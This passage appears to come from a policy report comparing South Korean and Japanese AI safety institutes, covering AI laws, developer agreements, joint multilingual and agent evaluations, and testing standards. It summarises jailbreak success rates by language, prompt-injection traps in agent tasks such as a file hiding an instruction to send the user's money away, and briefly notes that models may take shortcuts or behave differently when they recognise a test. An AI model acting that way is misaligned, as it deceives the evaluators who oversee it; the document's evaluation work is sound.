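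The cabinet did approve one government amendment in October, on training data. *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (이, 2026) reported that anyone who produces AI training data in a government project will have to supply it to a public platform, AI Hub, from April 2027, with exceptions for reasons such as trade secrets, privacy and national security. The amendment does not cover access to models, but it makes the lack of a rule on access harder to defend. If the state can require a funded company to share its data with the public, it could reasonably require the company to show its finished model to a few testers in confidence.

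On 6 November the presidential council on AI strategy adopted a framework for future AI laws. Under the framework, OhmyNews reported, ministries should consider amending the Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones. By 19 October, lawmakers in the current National Assembly had proposed 477 bills that mentioned AI. The council counted 15 on safety and trust, compared with 102 on preventing misuse.

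The council wants a separate law for defence and national security, which fall outside the Basic Act. This matters for the competition because SK Telecom has supplied A.X K1 for defence applications. The council also planned a task force on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to propose ten additions to the national AI action plan by June 2027. These could include a testing requirement, but the council has not announced one.

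Other governments are moving towards compulsory checks. Australia announced plans in November for a law that would require independent evaluation of the most advanced AI and create a dedicated regulator, according to 김. It had not yet decided which models the law would cover or when the law would take effect. New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, will require companies to publish their safety policies and report serious accidents within 72 hours.

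### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. Its main purpose is to encourage AI research and use. The law created a headquarters for AI strategy under the prime minister and required the government to adopt the AI Basic Plan, in which the cabinet later promised to enlarge J-AISI.

Article 16 is the part of the Act closest to a power of investigation. Under it, the government gathers information on AI developments in Japan and abroad, analyses cases in which improper use or development of AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and considers how to respond. It can give guidance, advice or information to developers, companies that use AI, and others. Another article requires companies to cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act has no fines for those that refuse.

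If criminals used a Japanese model to impersonate a bank, the government could study the case, ask the developer what safety tests it had run, and advise it to change the model. A company hoping for another GENIAC grant would have good reason to comply, but a foreign developer with no business in Japan could ignore such a request. J-AISI could not use Article 16 in either case to require testing of the next version before release.

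This approach lets officials respond to a new kind of harm without first proving that a model crossed a technical threshold, and it spares small developers paperwork designed for large companies like OpenAI. However, investigations usually start after someone has been harmed, and because there are no penalties, the system depends on companies caring what the government thinks.

The November 2026 draft would go further than the present Act. If it becomes law, J-AISI will have a stronger reason to ask developers for access, because the developers' duties would depend on how well a model performs.

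### Agreements with developers

Both countries have tried to secure cooperation from foreign developers through agreements. These are usually memoranda of understanding, which state what the parties intend to do but are not binding. J-AISI signed a memorandum on AI evaluation with Anthropic in October 2025. In 2026 the Korean AISI reached an agreement with OpenAI, which had already signed with the American, British and Japanese institutes, according to Digital Today.

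The science ministry itself signed an agreement with Anthropic on 18 June 2026. According to 박 (2026), *과기정통부-앤트로픽, AI 안전·사이버 보안 업무협약 체결*, the ministry hopes to work with the company to study how AI affects cyberattacks and defence, assess safety and misuse in Korean, and red-team autonomous agents. 김 presented the agreement as an extension of the government's earlier cooperation with OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

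| Parties | Date | Main subject | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-AISI and Anthropic | October 2025 | Evaluation of AI | Unclear |
| Korean AISI and OpenAI | 2026 | Methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Science ministry and Anthropic | June 2026 | Cyber risks, misuse in Korean, red teaming of agents | Unclear |
| Korean AISI and Kakao | September 2026 | Joint testing and development of test tools | Kakao supplies models and agents |

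The OpenAI agreement mainly covers sharing knowledge. OpenAI and the Korean AISI will exchange evaluation methods, benchmarks, and technical information to build tests that reflect Korean language and society. They left the specific tasks and timetable for later talks. The agreement could still help the Korean AISI, which is small, because OpenAI has run many more dangerous-capability tests. But an institute that learns its methods from a developer may also miss what the developer misses, so it needs other sources too.

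The Anthropic agreement is more promising because red teaming requires a system to attack. Even so, the ministry's testers could do some of that work through the ordinary public service. Access to a model can mean several things:

- the public service, with all its safeguards;
- a released model without its usual safeguards;
- an unreleased model, which the developer can still change.

An agreement that promises "red teaming" could involve any of these. The second kind is particularly useful for studying cyberattacks, and South Korea has no channel for the third. Neither government has publicly shown that its agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic provide the second or the third.

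As 심 described it, Kakao's agreement is more specific than the foreign ones about what the developer will hand over and when. It comes closest to a domestic pre-release arrangement, but it covers only one company and depends on that company's continued cooperation.

The Korean AISI has its clearest promise of access from a company that lost the first selection for the competition. By December 2026, no similar agreement was publicly known with LG, SK Telecom or Upstage, the three teams that still receive state support, or between J-AISI and any Japanese model developer. Several Japanese developers help J-AISI improve its evaluation tool, but they have not publicly agreed to let the institute test their models with it.

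## Joint tests and standards in the international network

The Korean AISI and J-AISI have both helped test foreign models alongside other governments' institutes. They do this through a network that the United States started in November 2024 and chaired for its first year. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

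After the first meeting, the members met in Paris, Vancouver, San Diego, India and Seoul. At the San Diego meeting in December 2025, they changed the network's name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Murakami (2026), in *JAI-Trust*, dates the new name to February 2026, but J-AISI's annual report, like the UK account, gives December 2025.

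The new name drops the word "safety". The British government wants better measurement so that people trust AI enough to adopt it. J-AISI points out that the scope of AI safety differs from country to country, so this narrower aim is probably easier for ten members to share. Governments can agree on a way to measure how often a model leaks passwords without agreeing on whether to regulate it.

### Three exercises

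*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) records what each member did in the network's joint tests. It found three published exercises and, as of October 2026, no later one. The Korean AISI's 2026 report with Singapore covers a similar subject to the third exercise, but only those two institutes took part.

| Exercise | Models | Korean AISI | J-AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Role unknown | Role unknown |
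| Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language tests | Graded and analysed Korean answers, translated cyber tests | Co-led the language tests, translated questions, ran its own tests in Japanese |
| Agents, July 2025 | Two unnamed models in the tests of leaks and fraud | Ran its own variations, graded and analysed Korean results, studied records of the cyber tests | Translated, graded and analysed the Japanese part |

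The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot. On one of its three benchmarks, which covered 14 languages, Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The pilot report does not name the other members that contributed.

### Two models in ten languages

The network presented a summary of the second exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), in Paris that February, and the full report followed in June. In the language tests, Singapore's institute asked Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 the same questions in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that both models have 20 to 30 billion parameters. The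 open-weight Mistral Large has more than 100 billion, so the paper probably has either that model's name or its size wrong.

Of the 699 questions, 251 were attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property violations. The organisers took them from existing question sets, including 48 from AnswerCarefully, the Japanese dataset that NII has also used to train its own model. The institutes produced more than 6,000 new prompts in the other nine languages with machine translation and native speakers.

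Another language model then judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People at the institutes also graded the answers, and their grade counted if the two disagreed. On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's were acceptable. The organisers did not reveal which model got which score. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, and results in every language were within about 10 to 15 percent of those in English.

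Both models were weakest against attempts to get past their safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them gave an acceptable answer to only about half of these prompts. J-AISI's analysis found that attacks on one model succeeded 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English. For the other model, the rates were 33 and 23 percent. A developer that tests only in English could badly underestimate how easily prompts in Japanese can defeat its safeguards.

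J-AISI also reported that one model gave acceptable answers to 91.7 percent of 48 AnswerCarefully questions in Japanese and 89.6 percent in English, a difference of one answer. J-AISI asked for a larger question set before anyone draws a conclusion from this difference.

The Korean AISI found that the models usually wrote fluent Korean but sometimes gave vague answers about Korea itself. They also used terminology inconsistently in specialised subjects such as cybersecurity and healthcare. Refusals in Korean tended to be indirect, as they were in Japanese, French and Farsi. Grading software that looks for a plain "I can't help with that" may miss these polite refusals.

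### When the judge is wrong

The judging model's assessments differed from the human graders' on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers, the highest rate of any language, and on 6.7 percent of the Korean ones.

In one French test, the model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it could not reveal the password but could remind the user that the password was not "Delta012". The judge wrongly decided that the model had kept the secret. The judge more often made mistakes when an answer began with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

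J-AISI published enough figures to show how much such errors matter. Its graders and the judge both assessed 400 Japanese answers from each model, with these results:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, also unacceptable according to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Missed by the judge | 40 | 19 |

An institute that relied on the judge alone would have reported that about 10 percent of Model 1's answers were unacceptable, half the rate the human graders found. For Model 2, it would have reported about 3 percent instead of 7.5. The judge still ranked the two models in the right order. Automatic judges may therefore be more reliable for comparing models than for deciding whether one is safe enough, but two models are too few to be sure.

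J-AISI thought the judge showed promise for screening because people agreed with it every time it marked an answer as unacceptable. But screening should mainly avoid missing problems, and the judge missed about half of them for one model and nearly two thirds for the other. It could help an institute find some bad answers quickly, but the institute couldn't rely on it to show that the remaining answers were acceptable.

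The true error rate may be even higher. The human graders could see the judge's decision and knew which model had written each answer, and either could have influenced them. J-AISI suggested hiding both in future tests.

### Testing agents

The third exercise tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks of sensitive information. Singapore led this part, and the institutes translated the tasks from English into eight languages, including Japanese and Korean.

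Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as reading a file that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or posting a set of messages, one of which included a password. The tools were simulated, so an agent that failed could not send any real money.

The rules for passing depended on the task. An agent passed if it refused the request for a fake passport but failed if it refused a harmless request, so it could not score well by refusing everything.

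The organisers used two models as agents and two others as judges. People and the judges disagreed on 15 to 41 percent of the results, depending on the judge, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. One judge officially supported only English, so some of the disagreement was predictable. An agent's work is also harder to grade than a single answer because the judge has to check every step, for example to detect that the agent did something harmful before claiming to have refused.

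The Korean AISI did more in this exercise than in the previous one. It ran its own variations, changing the model size and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. J-AISI had a smaller role than before. It had co-led the language tests, but in this exercise it worked on the Japanese part and has no recorded model runs. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also names Japan as a leader of the exercise, but Seah and colleagues name only Singapore and the United Kingdom.

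The British institute led the cybersecurity part. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests. Adan and colleagues identify the other two as the British and Australian institutes.

### Taking part without control

Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in a joint test does not alone enable an institute to evaluate models independently. An institute also needs the freedom to decide what to test and publish, the means to run and repeat the tests, and enough lasting support to continue. The institutes that led each exercise also ran its main tests and supplied its analysis tools. Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran and scored them with its own tools.

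The South Korean and Japanese institutes are in a stronger position than Kenya's. Each has run models in one of the network's exercises, and both have since tested models outside it. Adan and colleagues warn that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members', so an institute with no reported role may still have contributed. Still, South Korea has not led an exercise. An institute that mostly translates questions and grades answers for others learns a lot about language but less about choosing a risk, setting up a model and deciding when the result is reliable.

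### Why the results are not a verdict

None of the named models is South Korean or Japanese; they come from Meta and Google, which are American, and Mistral, which is French. The organisers of the agent exercise did not name their models. The smaller of the two used in the tests of leaks and fraud is unlikely to be Korean or Japanese, because it officially supported only English, French and Hindi among the languages tested, and a Korean or Japanese developer would almost certainly have included its own language. The larger model's origin is less certain because it was closed and its developer did not list the languages it supported.

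Even if a domestic model had been tested, the results would have revealed little about its safety. Both Vij et al. and Seah et al. state that the test results were not the main focus. The organisers wanted to find out whether translated questions still work, whether people and software grade alike, and how much a result depends on the test's setup. They chose different kinds of models because a problem that appears in two of them is more likely to come from the method.

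They also took shortcuts that would be hard to defend in a formal assessment. In the language exercise, they ran the test only once per language, and most languages had few graders. For the attacks on safeguards, they put the developer's instructions and the user's message into one block of text. Many real services keep the two separate to establish which the model should obey, and a model might resist attacks better that way.

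Keeping the models' names separate from the scores was reasonable for a trial of methods, but it also lets a government take part in every exercise without having to publish a bad result for a company it supports.

### Agreement on paper

In February 2026 the network set out eight points of agreement and five open questions, which the coordinator published as UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed that evaluators should:

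- decide what a test is for before running it;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- choose settings that suit the purpose, such as a model's best performance or its ordinary use;
- check the quality of the work even when money is short;
- describe each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to people who aren't specialists;
- state how uncertain the results are and make the tests realistic;
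- consider different languages and cultures.

The Korean AISI's tests of 42 models fall short of the second point, because outsiders can't repeat them from the published accounts.

The members had not settled whether every evaluation needs a risk model, an explanation of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. For a biology test, the risk model might identify which step in making a weapon an AI model could help with. The members also left open what evaluators should do first with limited resources, how much they should disclose, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of just the model.

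In 2026 the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes each wrote a paper on one of these questions. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except for details that would help an attacker or let developers train on the test questions. France's institute advised testers to identify which decision a test will inform and to begin with a quick check. UK AISI lists no such paper from South Korea or Japan.

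### What a careful tester does

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) turns some of this agreement into voluntary instructions for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading. The network, whose initials are NAAIMES, completed the document for the Seoul meeting.

Suppose a tester uses 500 chemistry questions to measure what a model can do. A badly worded prompt could make the model look weaker than it is, so the tester will want to try several. But if the tester keeps changing the prompt until the score rises, and then reports that score, the result will exaggerate the model's ability.

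The network therefore recommends three separate groups of questions. The tester could use five for early experiments, about 370 for improving the prompts and settings, and the remaining 125 only for the final result. If the model got 80 percent of those 125 right, the margin of error would be about seven points either way. That is too wide to tell two similar models apart, so the tester would need more questions. The network says the proportions are only a rule of thumb, and a tester with a very large set can use a smaller share for adjustments.

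The tester should run a small trial before the full test and repeat questions to see how much the answers vary. If software grades the answers, people should check a representative sample of the grades. The tester should keep the full record of questions and answers, and note the model's version, who ran it, the settings, and whether its safeguards were on. Someone should read some of the answers, because a model may have found a shortcut, such as looking up the solution online, or may behave differently if it recognises a test.

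The network warns that a faulty setup or a compressed version can make a model perform worse than it does elsewhere, which is especially relevant to institutes that download open-weight models. It advises comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap.

This is good advice, and a small institute could follow most of it, but the document mainly covers capability tests. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, most of the problems specific to testing agents, studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and how to interpret the results. Those subjects include much of what the Korean AISI tests and what J-AISI hopes to test. The network plans to work on agents next.

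### The standard led from ETRI

SC 42, a joint committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC, produces the main international standards for AI. On 3 November 2025, ISO established ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of how to test AI systems. ETRI calls it the first key AI testing standard that South Korea has led in the committee.

Jeon Jong-hong, a principal researcher in ETRI's standards section, proposed the document and edited it with Stuart Reid of STA Testing Consulting. ETRI describes that company as one of its startups, so people connected to ETRI had considerable influence over the text. The credit therefore belongs to ETRI, which hosts the Korean AISI. ETRI's announcement does not mention a role for the AISI.

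The document adapts existing standards for software testing to AI. Testers who follow it identify a system's risks, rank them and put the most effort into the most serious. For a bank's loan model, they would look for errors and gaps in the training data, such as too few young applicants. They would then test the trained model on its own, check whether it treats some groups unfairly, and give it misleading inputs designed to make it fail. They would keep testing the model once the bank was using it, because a model trained before a recession may rate applicants inaccurately during one.

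This covers more of a system's life than a single test would. But ETRI describes model testing as a check for "acceptable performance" in the intended use, which leaves testers to set a threshold, as J-AISI's evaluation tool does.

ETRI claims that the document provides criteria needed for the Korean AI Basic Act and the EU's AI law, and that it lays the groundwork for South Korea to lead in setting international norms. The first claim is plausible if regulators choose to refer to it. The second is ambitious for a technical specification, which ISO generally uses for subjects that are still developing.

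Several more specific documents are meant to build on it. ISO/IEC 42119-8 covers the quality and safety of generative AI that turns text prompts into text, including benchmark tests. ISO/IEC 42119-7, which Jeon is editing, covers red teaming and is closer to the two institutes' work. Work on it started in March 2025 and is meant to finish in December 2027. LG released a new version of its competition model about four months after the last one, so the standard will have to describe methods that remain useful after any particular attack stops working.

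### Japan's work on certification

In the year to March 2026, members of J-AISI's standards team served as secretaries for SC 42 and two of its working groups. J-AISI lists these posts as domestic work, so they probably belong to the Japanese committees that follow the international ones. The team also coordinated Japan's review of drafts up for a vote, and the institute took part in SC 42's general meetings in India and Australia.

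Its staff chaired the committees that drafted two Japanese standards, JIS Q 42005 and JIS Q 42006. The first corresponds to an international standard on assessing an AI system's effects on people and society, and the second to one on the bodies that audit how companies manage AI. Each committee met six times. The work followed a Japanese standard on AI management from the year before.

These standards deal mostly with how organisations behave. An auditor might check that a company has assigned responsibility for AI risks, keeps records and reviews complaints. These checks can prevent carelessness, but unless the auditor also looks at test results, a company could pass the audit and still release a model that explains how to make a bomb.

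SC 42 is also developing ISO/IEC 42007, a general framework for checking whether AI systems meet a standard. J-AISI discussed it with specialists in Europe while studying joint certification. The institute says this research aims to find a winning scenario for Japan. Murakami likewise wants Japanese-led standards to help the country's AI industry compete. Helping industry is a legitimate goal, since a company that could use one certificate in several countries would save money, but it is different from finding dangerous models.

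### Do shared methods have to come first?

The best argument for working on methods first is that an institute could otherwise publish a wrong result. J-AISI's figures show that an automatic judge could halve the apparent number of bad answers. If an institute made that mistake with a domestic model, customers would trust the model too much, and the institute would lose credibility when somebody repeated the test. Shared methods also let an institute use another country's results, which matters for an institute as small as South Korea's.

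This is a reason to take basic precautions, but not to wait for a complete set of standards. The institutes learned about the faulty judge by testing models, so they designed the next exercise with two judges and more detailed grading. The lessons about repeated runs and human checks were public by mid-2025, before South Korea announced its result for Kakao's model. An institute can publish a limited test with its method and margin of error, then improve it. ETRI's specification took five years, and J-AISI observes that AI products change every month or quarter.

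Some argue that standards can do much of the job instead, since a good standard could guide thousands of company testers and private auditors, many more people than either institute employs. That suits ordinary business products, but for a foundation model that might help with a cyberattack, a standard has the same weakness as J-AISI's voluntary guidance, because it describes how to test for the danger without ensuring that anyone does so.

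Standards work also appeals to governments for reasons unrelated to safety. Officials can count meetings, editors and published documents without embarrassing a domestic company. The work can still have value, but these incentives are a reason not to treat a country's influence in SC 42 as evidence that it tests its own models.

The institutes could do some testing while they work on methods, because material from the joint exercises is ready to use. The language exercise's questions are public, and the two institutes helped to translate or check them in Korean and Japanese. Either institute could put them to an open-weight domestic model, have people grade the answers without seeing a judge's opinion, and publish the results. When testing NII's model, they would have to leave out the questions from AnswerCarefully, a dataset it was trained on. They would also have to check whether other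 developers had trained on the remaining questions. The test would show whether models built for Korean and Japanese users resist attacks in those languages better than the foreign models did, though it would not detect the most serious dangers.
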